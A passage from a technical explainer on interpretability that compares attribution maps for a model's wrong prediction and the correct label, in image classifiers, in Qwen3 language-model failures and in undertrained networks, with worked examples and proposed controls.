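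CASE, Williamson and colleagues' own method, takes the gradient for one class and removes the component that points in the same direction as the average gradient of the classes the network most often confuses with it. Its success on a test of overlap is therefore partly built in. CASE did not generally find more influential pixels than its competitors. On ResNet, removing the highest-valued pixels lowered the network's confidence in its prediction by 0.141 with CASE and 0.136 with Grad-CAM, a difference that was not statistically significant. On VGG, LayerCAM and ScoreCAM both produced significantly larger drops than CASE. A method needs both class sensitivity and faithfulness, which are separate properties, before it can be used to compare labels.

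For error analysis, the overlap test should use the predicted and true labels of misclassified images. The true label may rank far below second place, so passing the test on the top two classes of correctly classified images doesn't guarantee passing it here. Reporting the median overlap is also better than reporting only the p-value, because with hundreds of images even a median slightly below 50% can be statistically significant.

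### Drawing both maps on one scale

Plotting software usually rescales each map so that its highest value gets the strongest colour. This hides any difference in strength between the two labels and can mislead readers. For example, Selvaraju and colleagues changed the pixels of a photograph of a boxer and a tiger cat by amounts too small to see, until VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of boxer fell from 0.40 to about $10^{-20}$, yet the Grad-CAM maps for boxer and tiger cat still marked the correct animals.

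The researchers present this as evidence that Grad-CAM is robust to such attacks. It is also a reason for caution when studying errors, because a clear map of the dog for the label "boxer" might suggest that the network nearly predicted that label, even though the airliner logit was about 46 points higher.

Dividing both maps by the largest absolute value in either one, and using the same colour for zero in both, puts them on one scale. In the example of the husky in the snow, the largest contribution is the 2.5 points that snow adds for wolf. Dividing by 2.5 gives (1, 0.6, 0.2) for wolf and (0, 0.8, 0.4) for husky, in the order snow, muzzle, ears. If the husky map were rescaled separately, the muzzle would have a value of 1, the same as snow in the wolf map, although it contributes only 2 points.

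Both maps must come from the same method, layer and type of target, since a logit map and a probability map have different units. Printing the two logits, the two probabilities and the rank of the true label next to the maps also helps, because a true label ranked second with a probability of 0.40 and one ranked 300th can have equally neat maps but need different explanations.

### Adding the contrastive map and deleting regions

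The third map is the contrastive attribution, computed from the raw signed values. Its highest positive values mark the regions that favour the wrong class over the right one, so these are the regions to delete.

An older method, which Selvaraju and colleagues called "counterfactual explanations", reverses the sign of the gradient of one class's logit. The resulting map marks regions whose removal should make the network more confident in that class. In the cat-and-dog photograph, the map for the cat marks the dog. The method works when the competing evidence is a separate object, but it can fail when both classes depend on the same object, as in Wang and Wang's albatross photograph.

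The predicted label's lead can change by the same amount for different reasons, so it helps to record both logits after each deletion, as well as the new prediction. If the predicted label's logit falls and the true label's stays the same, the region supported only the wrong class, as the snow does for the husky. If both fall but the predicted label's falls further, the region contains features of both classes. If the true label's logit rises, something in the region counted directly against it. If neither changes much, the map was wrong about that region.

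Deleting part of an image makes the image unusual, which can change the prediction by itself. One control is to delete several other regions of the same size. Another is to repeat the deletion with a different filling, such as a blur instead of a grey patch. If the prediction changes only when the marked region is deleted, and changes with both fillings, that region probably caused the mistake.

Even then, the result applies to one photograph. To show that a network relies on a cue in general, researchers have to change the cue across a whole set of images. Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, did this with a coloured patch they had added to most of their photographs of cats and dogs, usually red for cats and blue for dogs. A small network trained on these photographs classified 96.5% of similar test images correctly. In their examples with red and blue patches, several gradient-based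 attribution methods placed almost all of the attribution inside the patch. When the researchers assigned the colours at random, accuracy fell to 54%, barely better than guessing, which confirmed that the network relied on the patch, as the attribution maps had suggested.

### Grad-CAM's analysis of VGG-16 errors

In 2016, soon after Grad-CAM was introduced, Selvaraju and colleagues listed ImageNet photographs that VGG-16 had misclassified and made maps for both the correct and the predicted class. They used Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a class-sensitive Grad-CAM map by a finely detailed guided backpropagation map.

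In one photograph, the network predicted "sandbar" from the foreground, while the map for the true label, "volcano", marked the volcano. Selvaraju and colleagues attribute errors like this partly to ambiguous classes, since the dataset allows only one label for a picture that shows two things. They say a person would struggle to understand another prediction, "syringes", without the map for that class. They conclude that predictions that look unreasonable can have reasonable explanations.

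The volcano picture supports this fairly well, because the two maps mark different objects and both labels describe something in the scene. But the published evidence is four photographs, and the researchers judged by eye whether each explanation was reasonable. They did not cover the foreground to see whether "volcano" would become the top prediction. Without such a test, a plausible map is weak evidence, because someone who knows the predicted label can often find something in the marked area that resembles it.

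In a study of a biased dataset, Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. The network was 82% accurate on the test set, but it classified several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. Attribution maps for its predictions highlighted faces and hairstyles. The researchers then found that 78% of the doctors in the training pictures were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of pictures in each class the same, and the retrained network was 90% accurate.

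This is stronger evidence than the four photographs, because the maps led to a hypothesis about the training data and changing the data improved the results. It doesn't prove that the network used hair rather than, say, clothing that differed between men and women in the pictures. Covering the hair in the misclassified photographs would have tested that directly.

### Searching for regions that restore the true label

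We can also search for the parts of the picture on which the network gives the right answer, instead of deleting the regions that a map marks. Gu, Zhang and colleagues did this in *PhaseWin* (June 2026), using 2,000 misclassified ImageNet images for each of three networks. They ran every attribution method twice, once for the predicted label and once for the true label. Two of the networks are versions of CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with the names of the classes as text. The third, ResNet-101, is a conventional classifier.

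The software first divides each image into 50 patches that follow its colours and edges. Greedy search starts with no patches selected. At each step it tries every remaining patch and adds the one that most increases this score:

$$G(S) = p(S) + 1 - p(U \setminus S)$$

$U$ is the set of all patches, $p(S)$ is the target's probability when only the selected patches are visible, and $p(U \setminus S)$ is its probability when only the selected patches are hidden. The search therefore favours patches that produce the label when shown alone and remove it when hidden. The attribution is the order in which the patches are selected.

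The insertion score is the average target probability as the patches appear in that order. The table compares greedy search with PhaseWin, a faster version of it, and with two older methods, the plain gradient and RISE. RISE hides random parts of the image thousands of times and averages the results. The last column shows the highest target probability reached as patches appear in the greedy order, averaged over the images.

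| Network and target | Gradient | RISE | PhaseWin | Greedy search | Peak with greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, predicted label | 0.261 | 0.413 | 0.642 | 0.684 | 0.89 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, true label | 0.100 | 0.199 | 0.429 | 0.483 | 0.74 |
| CLIP RN101, predicted label | 0.189 | 0.254 | 0.426 | 0.483 | 0.74 |
| CLIP RN101, true label | 0.061 | 0.098 | 0.219 | 0.275 | 0.48 |
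| ResNet-101, predicted label | 0.275 | 0.373 | 0.631 | 0.667 | 0.87 |
| ResNet-101, true label | 0.090 | 0.146 | 0.387 | 0.436 | 0.66 |

Attribution for the predicted label scores higher than attribution for the true label with every method and every network. With greedy search, the predicted label scores 0.684 and the true label 0.483 on CLIP ViT-L/14, compared with 0.667 and 0.436 on ResNet-101. Gu and colleagues expected this, since the predicted label is already the network's strongest response. They describe attribution for the true label as the harder task of recovering evidence that is in the image but that the network underuses.

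Part of the gap arises because every run ends with the complete image, on which the model gives the predicted label a higher probability than the true one. On CLIP ViT-L/14, the average peak probabilities for integrated gradients were 0.32 for the true label and 0.69 for the predicted label. A run's peak can't be lower than its final value, so these are upper limits on the average probabilities for the complete image. Because the predicted label ends higher, revealing the patches in random order would probably give it a higher score too. To compare the labels fairly, we could subtract from each label's score the average score of random orders for that label.

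The gradient's results are another reason to check a method before comparing labels. Gu and colleagues also report a deletion score, the average target probability as patches are removed, starting with the most important. Removing the most important patches first leaves the same images as revealing the least important ones first, so the deletion score is essentially the insertion score of the reversed ranking. For the true label on CLIP ViT-L/14, the gradient has an insertion score of 0.100 and a deletion score of 0.097, so its ranking is hardly better than the reverse. For the predicted label, the scores are 0.261 and 0.283, so its ranking is worse than the reverse. We would therefore learn very little about this network's mistakes from any difference between the two gradient maps.

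The peaks are more informative about the errors. Greedy search raised the true label's probability to an average peak of 0.74 on CLIP ViT-L/14. A label that isn't the top prediction has a probability of at most one half, and no probability can exceed one, so the true label must have been the top prediction at some point in at least 48% of the runs. The same calculation gives at least 32% for ResNet-101. In a large share of the errors, then, the network gives the right answer when it sees only certain parts of the photograph.

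The search's success may not mean that the network had recognised the object and erred because of the rest of the picture. The search used about 1,750 model evaluations per image to choose patches that raised the target's probability, so it had many chances to find a favourable combination. A few isolated patches on a blank background also look unlike anything in the training data, and a network may respond to them in odd ways. Perhaps the same search could produce "teapot" from a photograph with no teapot.

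The classification results in *PhaseWin* cover only the predicted and true labels, so they can't rule out this possibility. To test it, for each error we could choose 19 classes that aren't in the picture but whose probabilities on the complete image are similar to the true label's. We would then run the same search for the true label and all 19 absent classes. If the true label were no different from the others, it would have the highest peak in about one image in 20. If it has the highest peak much more often than that, the picture contains evidence for it that the network can use. The starting probabilities need to be similar because the true label could too easily reach a higher peak than a class that started much lower.

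This control multiplies the computation for each image by 20. PhaseWin reduces the computation by testing all the remaining patches once, accepting the best, and then rechecking only the other promising ones before testing everything again. On misclassified images, it needed between 48% and 60% as many evaluations as greedy search. Gu and colleagues report that it kept 93% of greedy search's insertion score for predicted labels but 87% for true labels, so if PhaseWin fails to recover a true label, it is worth running the full greedy search before concluding that the label can't be recovered.

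### When both maps mark the same place

Sometimes the two maps hardly differ. *BarkNet-Lite* (Ali, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) reports this for a small network that identifies 20 tree species in Bangladesh from photographs of their bark. The network misclassified 88 of 2,149 test images. In the misclassified images examined in the paper, the Grad-CAM maps for the true and predicted species highlighted the same patch of bark. The researchers conclude that the network uses the right part of the image but can't tell the species apart, and they recommend higher-resolution images.

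Other results support part of this. In these errors, the network gave the wrong species an average probability of 0.55 and the true species 0.20, and in 22 of them the true species had more than 0.30. The true species was the network's second choice in roughly three quarters of the errors, so accuracy rises from 95.9% to 98.9% when either of the top two choices can count as correct. The network also tends to confuse similar trees. Its most common error was mistaking lychee for *Monoon longifolium*, and both can have smooth, dark grey-brown bark.

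The maps support the argument less than they seem to. Grad-CAM often gives overlapping maps for a network's first and second choices, as the tests on ResNet and VGG showed, and most of these errors involve such a pair. Ali and colleagues checked that the maps change when they randomise the network's weights, and that the regions Grad-CAM marks affect the score more than random regions do (insertion scores of 0.476 and 0.354). These checks show that the maps depend on the trained network, but not that they depend on the class, since a method could pass both and still return the same map for lychee and mango.

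Overlap is also likely because the trunk fills much of the frame and holds the evidence for every species. The maps have only 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels of the input, which Ali and colleagues acknowledge is too coarse to show individual cracks in the bark. The network could be using one crack for lychee and another nearby for *Monoon longifolium*, and both would fall in the same cell. The paper gives no measure of how far the maps overlap.

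Three further tests could distinguish these possibilities. The overlap test would show whether Grad-CAM ever separates two species in this network. A contrastive map from an earlier layer, which has a finer grid, might reveal differences within the patch. Retraining the network on closer or sharper photographs would test the researchers' explanation. If errors between similar species then became much rarer but other errors did not, resolution was probably the problem.

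### What the patterns suggest

The comparison can also reveal that the network was right and the dataset's label was wrong. Kroeger and Bindschaedler found likely cases in a network that classifies hair colour in photographs of celebrities. They grouped photographs that produced similar activations at several layers. The network predicted "blond" for all eight photographs in one group, but four had a different label. All eight people had similar hairstyles and very light brown hair, so the researchers suspect that the labels are inconsistent or that the boundary between hair colours is unclear. In a group of men with short, dark hair, five were labelled "black" although they looked like the others, who were labelled "brown".

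Some odd errors in their results have a different explanation. In another group, the network classified several brown-haired women as blond, and the researchers think the warm background colours were responsible. A heat map alone can't show whether the true label is mistaken, because a map for a mistaken label looks like any other. The simplest check is to ask several people to relabel the photograph without seeing the recorded label or the prediction.

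The table lists four patterns that can appear once the method has passed the class-sensitivity test, and possible explanations for each. The patterns can occur together. For example, the maps may mark different regions, and removing one of those regions may restore the true label. "Recovered" means that the true label becomes the network's top class.

| Pattern | Hypothesis | Test that would support it |
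|---|---|---|
| The maps mark different regions | The picture contains two objects from the list of classes, or the background favours the wrong class. The recorded label may also name the less prominent object. | Cover each region in turn and record both logits. If the background seems responsible, change it across many images and measure accuracy. Ask people to list everything in the picture. |
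| The maps mark the same region | The network finds the right object but can't separate the two classes, or the map is too coarse to show the difference. | Make a contrastive map at a finer layer. Retrain with sharper images and see whether errors between these two classes become rarer. |
| The true label is recovered only after a region is removed | The network can recognise the object, but the region gives more support to the wrong class. | Remove other regions of the same size, and use a different filling. Run the same procedure for absent classes with similar starting probabilities. The true label should recover much more often than they do. |
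| The true label is never recovered, even with greedy search | The network has not learned the class, the object is too small or hidden, or the recorded label is mistaken. | Measure accuracy on other images of the class. If it is low, the network probably hasn't learned the class. If it is high, crop the image closely around the object and ask people to label it without seeing either label. |

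## Comparing the wrong token and the right token in a language model

A language model is also a classifier. Its classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, which are words, word pieces and punctuation marks. The Qwen3 models discussed below have about 150,000 of them. At every step, the model computes a logit for each token in the vocabulary. Its input features are the tokens of the text so far.

The true label is harder to define for a language model than for a photograph. When the model reads an existing text, the next token can serve as the true label, as it does in training. But that token is only what one writer chose, and another might have been just as good. When the model writes its own answer, there is no recorded next token to use as the label.

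Inseq, a library for explaining text models, lets the user specify both tokens. In Inseq's *Custom Attribution Targets for Contrastive Attribution*, a model translates "I said hi to the manager" into Italian, and the user compares the masculine article "il" with the feminine "la". The model favours "il", but the English sentence doesn't give the manager's gender, so both are correct and there is no error to explain. The attribution can still show what makes the model prefer the masculine form, which is useful for studying bias.

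Other answers are wrong without containing a single wrong token, such as an essay that never makes its point. An error also affects the text after it. If a model writes that the capital of France is Lyon and adds that the Rhône flows through it, the second statement is true of Lyon but continues the mistake. It is therefore more useful to compare the wrong and right tokens at the position where the answer first went wrong.

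### Finding two tokens to compare

In April 2026, researchers published a procedure for finding such pairs of tokens and tried it on model failures from four benchmarks. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. GAIA2 sets tasks in simulated apps, MATH consists of competition math problems, and EvalPlus asks for short computer programs. The failures on IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus came from Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with 0.6 billion parameters.

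The procedure starts with the first token that makes a correct answer go wrong. Four larger language models each propose a token, and people check the majority's choice. At least two of the four picked exactly the same token in 74% of the failures on IFEval, 57% on EvalPlus and 56% on MATH. Agreement rose to between 87% and 89% when choices up to three tokens apart also counted. The proposals are usually close together but not always identical, and moving by even one position changes the logits to explain.

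The researchers then look for an alternative among the model's ten most likely tokens at that position, taking the highest-ranked one that could plausibly lead to a more correct answer. If none qualifies, they check the top ten tokens of a larger Qwen3 model, and if that also fails, they choose one by hand. They keep the pair only if the answer recovers when the alternative replaces the wrong token, and if the wrong token's logit exceeds the alternative's by more than 1, which makes the wrong token more than 2.7 times as likely.

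Finally, they attribute the gap between the two logits with AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers. Input tokens with positive values push the model towards the wrong token, and those with negative values push it towards the alternative.

Most failures never reached this last step.

| Benchmark | Failures that passed | Excluded: no suitable alternative | Excluded: no identifiable first wrong token |
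|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 20.8% | 67.3% | 0% |
| GAIA2 | 17.0% | 68% | 5% |
| MATH | 40.7% | 37.7% | 6.7% |
| EvalPlus | 19.6% | 36.8% | 43.3% |

The other excluded cases were answers that never ended and pairs whose gap was too small. The published figures don't add up exactly (the exclusions for IFEval come to 86.5%, which would leave 13.5%), so small differences between benchmarks mean little.

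These rules select failures that changing a single token can fix. If a model can't do the mathematics, changing one token rarely corrects its answer, so the rules usually exclude such failures before attribution. The results below therefore describe only a few near misses (21 on IFEval, 19 on EvalPlus and 17 on MATH).

The researchers checked whether the choice of alternative matters. They tried three other token pairs for each of 12 failures, and on average 7.5 of the ten input tokens with the highest positive values stayed the same. This is reassuring for failures that had several acceptable alternatives, but it doesn't apply to the larger number that had none.

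### The forbidden comma

In one IFEval task, the user asks for a Shakespearean-style itinerary for a trip to Japan and forbids commas. Qwen3-0.6B begins "In the land of thy golden halls" and then writes a comma. The attribution compares this comma with the alternative token "and". The word "commas" in the instruction should have a negative value, since it is the reason not to write one. It doesn't in Qwen3-0.6B, but it clearly does in the larger Qwen3-4B when given the same text.

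The researchers classify this as giving too little weight to a relevant token, but that may not be quite right. When they compared attribution methods on the same example, AttnLRP gave high importance to "not allowed" and "commas", whereas the plain gradient highlighted "Japan" and "Shakespearean". Both findings can hold if "commas" has a positive value in the small model. In that case the model does use the word, but the word makes it more likely to write a comma.

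An attribution of the comma alone could easily fail to show the difference between the two models. Suppose the contributions to the two logits are as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Source | Small model, comma | Small model, "and" | Large model, comma | Large model, "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer so far | 9 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Ban on commas | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Logit | 10 | 8 | 10 | 11 |

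The comma's score has the same attribution in both models, 9 for the answer so far and 1 for the ban, although only the small model breaks the rule. The large model obeys because the ban raises the score of "and". Attributing the gap between the two tokens' scores shows this effect, with the ban's value going from 0 in the small model to −3 in the large one.

### Copying one word too many

In another IFEval task, the user asks for two names for a new tonic, in double angle brackets, and tells the model to repeat the request word for word before answering. Qwen3-0.6B repeats the request correctly. It should then open the brackets for the first name, but it writes "First" instead. "First" is the next word in the prompt, where the instruction to repeat the request begins, so the model seems to have kept copying.

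The logit gap was 5.25, which makes "First" about 191 times as likely as the brackets ($e^{5.25} \approx 191$). In the heat map, "First" has a large positive value, while the brackets in the prompt and the word "brackets" have substantial negative ones. The map shows which tokens pushed the model toward each output, but not why the gap was so large.

The researchers therefore built an attribution graph by tracing how these values pass from one token position to another through the network's 28 layers. At first, the values for "First" and for the brackets grow at similar rates. At layer 16, the value for the brackets jumps from 6.7 to 14.0 and overtakes the value for "First". After that, "First" adds to the final position at layers 18, 20 and 23, and the brackets add to it at layers 22 and 24. In total, the additions from "First" outweigh those from the brackets.

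The comparison suggests that the formatting instruction had a strong effect by layer 16 and that later layers outweighed it. A map for "First" alone would probably have pointed to the same word in the prompt and suggested that the model had ignored the instruction. To test the hypothesis that later layers outweighed the instruction, we could reduce what "First" adds at layers 18, 20 and 23 and see whether the model then opens the brackets.

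### What the failures had in common

For each failure, two annotators judged whether the heat map explained the error, whether only the graph did, or whether neither was enough. The heat map was enough in most cases on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus. Across IFEval, EvalPlus and MATH, it was not enough for 23 of the 57 failures.

Too little weight on relevant tokens was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks. It was the only problem in 70% of the IFEval failures that the annotators could classify, and it occurred with too much weight on irrelevant tokens in another 25%. An EvalPlus task shows the opposite pattern. The program must list the even digits between two numbers, $a$ and $b$, which may come in either order. Qwen3-0.6B starts the range at $a$ instead of the smaller number, and the heat map shows a high value for the "(a" in the function's first line. In Qwen3-8B, the same token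 contributes much less.

These categories depend on human judgement. Before the annotators discussed their definitions, they agreed on whether an error had an explanation in 71% of cases on IFEval, 50% on MATH and 47% on EvalPlus. They agreed on the pattern in 39% to 58% of cases. After the discussion, agreement on EvalPlus rose to 88% for whether an error had an explanation and 83% for the pattern. The annotators also knew the correct answer, which makes it easy to see a neglected instruction in an attribution map.

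A masking test gives more objective evidence. For 60 failures from all four benchmarks, the researchers hid the input tokens with the highest values one after another until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice.

| Method | Average number of tokens hidden | Failures in which the wrong token lost first place |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP (an earlier variant) | 2.0 | 100% |
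| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

The two LRP methods clearly find influential tokens faster than the gradient does. But the last column's name, "fix rate", is too strong, because the test doesn't require the correct token to become the top prediction. With "halls" hidden, the model might just predict another unsuitable word instead of the comma. The comparison also lacks a control with randomly chosen tokens.

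The method did worst on MATH, where neither the heat map nor the graph explained a substantial share of the errors. In one error, Qwen3-0.6B has to continue the approximation $(1.0175)^{20} \approx 1.4$ and writes 0 instead of 1 (the value is about 1.415). All the numbers it needs are in the text, so there may be no neglected word to find. The error probably lies in how the network calculates the power. The researchers think explaining it would require tracing individual neurons, whereas their graphs treat all the activity at one token position in one layer as a single node.

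### The same failures in larger models

To investigate whether a larger model corrects these errors because it pays more attention to the instruction, the researchers gave Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B the IFEval texts on which Qwen3-0.6B had failed and measured the gap between the same two tokens. The gap shrank in most cases and became negative in the majority, which means the larger model preferred the alternative token.

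They also divided each text into the instruction, the rest of the request and the answer so far. In Qwen3-0.6B, the instruction's average value was not negative, so on balance it didn't favour the correct token, but in the two larger models it clearly did. The values for the other two parts moved in the same direction. All three parts had negative values where the larger models corrected the error, but where they didn't, the values were almost the same as in the small model. The researchers conclude that larger models genuinely improve and don't merely rely on different superficial cues.

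The change in the instruction's value supports this, but part of the result follows from the measurement. The values divide the gap, although with AttnLRP they don't add up to it exactly. When the gap turns negative, at least some of the values must usually turn negative too. The informative result is therefore how much of the change comes from the instruction, and the values of the other two parts also changed.

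Because all these cases were selected as failures of Qwen3-0.6B, almost any other competent model would get some of them right. A second model of the same size, trained separately, would show how much improvement to expect without any increase in size. The trend with model size also isn't always smooth. In one MATH failure, the values at the final position, averaged over the layers, favour the wrong token by 0.69 in the 0.6B model, the correct token by 1.29 in the 1.7B model, and the wrong token again by 0.17 in the 4B model. In the 8B model they are close to zero.

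The researchers also followed the gaps through the training of another model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, and found that they shrank steadily.

### Which tokens an attribution graph includes

In the example with "First", people chose both tokens before building the graph. The better-known attribution graphs start instead from the model's own most likely tokens. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained an auxiliary network to imitate part of a language model with units, called features, that are easier to interpret than the model's own. Their graphs lead from the words of the prompt through the active features to the possible next tokens. Anthropic, the company behind this work, released tools for making such graphs, and its announcement, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), described the graphs as partly revealing how a model decides "on a particular output".

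By default, the open-source library *circuit-tracer* selects as outputs either the ten most likely tokens or the smallest set of top tokens that makes up 95% of the probability, whichever is fewer (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025). The PyPI page for version 0.5.0 lists the same defaults.

With these settings, the graph can omit the correct token when the model is confidently wrong. If "First" had a probability of 0.96, it would be the only output in the graph. If only two tokens had appreciable probability, a logit gap of $\ln(0.95/0.05)$, or about 2.9, would be enough to exclude the second. The correct token is likely to appear when the gap is only slightly above 1. Tokens outside the model's top ten are always missing.

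Even when the graph includes a token as an output, it may omit most of the features that support that token. The full graph is too large to read, so the software removes the less influential features. Ameisen and colleagues weight each output token by its probability at this stage and keep the features responsible for about 80% of the total influence. A token 191 times less likely than "First" has a probability of at most about 0.5%, so the software would probably remove features that support only that token. A reader might then wrongly conclude that no features in the model supported the brackets.

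The user can avoid this by choosing the targets. Hanna and colleagues' library accepts other functions of the logits, including the difference between two tokens, and PyPI lists a demonstration notebook on custom targets. When the model makes an error, it makes sense to build one graph for the difference between the wrong and correct tokens and another for the correct token alone, because evidence shared by both tokens cancels in the difference.

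Attribution for the correct token can still miss the cause of an error. By default the graphs show only active features, but a model can also fail because something kept a useful feature inactive. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when the model recognises a name. To explain an invented answer, we need to know why these features were inactive, but the graph omits them. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about a known person, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an unknown one, "Michael Batkin".

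The graphs also treat attention, the mechanism that moves information between token positions, as fixed. They show which information moved but not why. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain why the model attended to it. The tonic error looks like similar copying, so a graph might trace "First" to the same word in the prompt without explaining the mistake.

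There is less evidence about how well these graphs describe errors than about how well they describe correct predictions. Ameisen and colleagues' largest auxiliary network for their 18-layer test model matched that model's top prediction in 50% of cases, but they measured this only on tokens that the model had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. For a single prompt, they add correction terms that make the two networks' outputs match exactly, but the networks may still compute those outputs differently. If a graph attributes an error to a feature, the next step is to suppress that feature in the original model and record the logits of the wrong and right tokens.

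## Undertrained models and training checkpoints

The choice between the true label and the predicted label usually matters most at the start of training, when the two differ most often. A network that guesses at random among 1,000 equally common classes predicts the wrong label for about 99.9% of images. The fully trained VGG-16 did so for about 30%.

A network that gives every image the same label is right for only one in 1,000, the same as a network that guesses at random. Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023), in *Initial Guessing Bias*, derive a lower bound on the error for the cases in between. If a dataset has $C$ equally common classes and the network assigns a share $G$ of the images to one of them, at least $G - 1/C$ of the predictions are wrong, because only $1/C$ of the images belong to that class. With ten classes and half of the images assigned to one of them, the true and predicted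 labels differ on at least 40% of the images.

### Three limits of the log-probability gradient

How the two attributions differ depends on how confident the network is. The gradient of a class's log-probability is its logit gradient minus the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients. If every class has the same probability, this becomes a plain average:

$$\nabla \log p_c = \nabla z_c - \frac{1}{C}\sum_k \nabla z_k$$

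Each attribution then shows what separates its class from the average class. Apart from a constant factor, this is the mean contrast that Wang and Wang discuss. It weights all the other classes equally, which is reasonable here because the network doesn't favor any one of them.

If the network is confident and right, as with Cai's axolotl, the true and predicted labels are the same, $p_y$ is close to one, and the gradient for that label vanishes.

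If the network is confident and wrong, $p_{\hat{y}}$ is close to one and the gradient for the predicted label vanishes. The gradient for the true label doesn't:

$$\nabla \log p_y \approx \nabla z_y - \nabla z_{\hat{y}} = -\nabla (z_{\hat{y}} - z_y)$$

This is the contrastive gradient with its sign reversed, so the true-label map already shows why the wrong class won.

If the target is the plain probability instead, its extra factor $p_c$ makes every gradient 1,000 times smaller when 1,000 classes are equally probable.

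### A near tie can produce the same map

We can imitate an undertrained model by multiplying all the weights of the wolf, husky and fox classifier by 0.1. The logits for the husky in the snow become 0.45, 0.30 and 0.20. Multiplying the weights by 10 instead makes the classifier extremely confident. The attributions are gradient times input, in the order snow, muzzle, ears.

| Weights multiplied by | Probabilities of wolf, husky, fox | Log-probability of wolf | Log-probability of husky |
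|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.379, 0.326, 0.295 | (0.141, 0.013, −0.031) | (−0.109, 0.063, 0.019) |
| 1 | 0.766, 0.171, 0.063 | (0.55, −0.02, −0.12) | (−1.95, 0.48, 0.38) |
| 10 | almost 1, $3 \times 10^{-7}$, $10^{-11}$ | all smaller than 0.00001 | (−25, 5, 5) |

The first row is close to the uniform limit, which would give (−0.100, 0.067, 0.017) for the husky. The last row shows the confident-and-wrong limit, where the wolf attribution has almost disappeared and the husky attribution is the logit difference with its sign reversed.

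The logit attributions show none of this once the software rescales them. The attributions for the wolf logit are (2.5, 1.5, 0.5) in the original classifier and (0.25, 0.15, 0.05) in the weak one, and both become (1, 0.6, 0.2) when the largest value is set to 1. The attributions for the difference between the wolf and husky logits become (1, −0.2, −0.2) in both. Yet the original classifier assigns wolf 4.5 times the probability of husky, while the weak one assigns it 1.16 times the probability.

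Deleting the snow doesn't distinguish the two classifiers either if we record only the predicted label, because both then predict husky. The probability of husky does distinguish them, since it rises from 0.17 to 0.63 in the original classifier but only from 0.33 to 0.36 in the weak one. Printing the probabilities next to a heat map is therefore especially important for an undertrained model.

### When the winning class reflects the starting weights

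An untrained network's probabilities are often not nearly uniform, even though it has learned nothing. *Initial Guessing Bias* compares two small untrained networks on the dogs and cats in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten equally large classes. The network with tanh activations and average pooling most often labelled about half of the pictures as dogs. The one with ReLU and max pooling most often gave nearly all the pictures the same label, and which label it gave depended on its random starting weights.

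An untrained network can predict the same class for almost every picture because part of each logit doesn't depend on the picture. ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the hidden units have positive averages over the dataset. The random weights of the final layer turn those averages into a different constant for each class. If the constants differ by more than the logits vary between pictures, the network predicts the same class for almost all of them. Max pooling can also cause this bias, and extra layers amplify it. The bias also appears in a pretrained network when someone replaces the final layer with a random one, a common way to adapt a network to a new task.

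Network design can prevent much of this. In *Where You Place the Norm Matters*, Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues (2025) studied normalisation layers, which keep activations within a standard range. Placing these layers after the activation function kept untrained networks close to neutral, while the widely used placement before it often left a strong bias. Their theory covers simple fully connected networks with random inputs, so counting the predictions is safer for other designs.

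In *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025) found an extreme case of this bias in an untrained ResNet-50, which gave one CIFAR-10 class an average probability close to one. The other nine classes make up 90% of the images, so the network was confidently wrong on most images before training. With the standard loss, the average probability of the true label moved to about 0.1 for every class during the first epoch (one pass through the training data), then rose. The network may therefore have passed through all three limits, from confident errors to near-uniform probabilities to confident correct answers. The averages don't prove the middle stage, because confident guesses spread randomly over ten classes would also average 0.1.

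The loss function affects how long the initial favourite lasts. When Pellegrino and colleagues used a loss that ignores any example whose true label has a probability of 0.1 or less, the network favoured the same class throughout training. Predicted-label maps from such a network could keep explaining that class for many epochs.

Untrained language models can also favour particular tokens. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave untrained models random sequences of tokens and recorded the top prediction for each. With one set of starting weights, a GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion parameters and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens predicted the same token for 10.2% of the sequences. Different starting weights produced a different favourite. The researchers call the effect consistent across architectures, but in a small LLaMA-style model the favourite appeared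 in at most 0.09% of cases, compared with about 0.04% for the most frequent token under uniform guessing. They also report that traces of the bias survive training well enough to identify a model's starting weights, though this doesn't show that the traces cause a trained model's mistakes.

A predicted-label map can be badly misleading when the initial weights determine which label the network predicts. Suppose an untrained network's logits average 5.0 for dog and 1.0 for cat over all photographs, and one photograph of a cat gets 5.2 and 1.1. If the network uses ReLUs and has no bias terms, an all-zero input gets logits of zero. Integrated gradients with that baseline then divides dog's whole lead of 4.1 among the pixels, even though dog leads by 4.0 on average. Using many other photographs as baselines and averaging the results leaves only 0.1 to divide, which is the part specific to this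 photograph.

The true-label map is no better at this stage. No label has influenced the weights yet, so "cat" is only a name for one of the outputs, and swapping the names of the two outputs would swap the maps. The cat map becomes informative about cats only after training has linked that output to pictures of cats.

A simple check is to count how many images receive each label and see what the network predicts for random noise. If most photographs and the noise all get the same label, the map probably reflects the starting weights more than the picture. Repeating the attribution with different starting weights is a stronger test, since a pattern that depends on one set of weights should disappear.

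### Which target to hold fixed

Researchers often compare attributions from several checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved during training. The true label of an image stays the same at every checkpoint, but the predicted label can change. If it changes between two checkpoints, their predicted-label maps explain the scores of different classes, so the difference between the maps reflects both the change of class and the change in the network.

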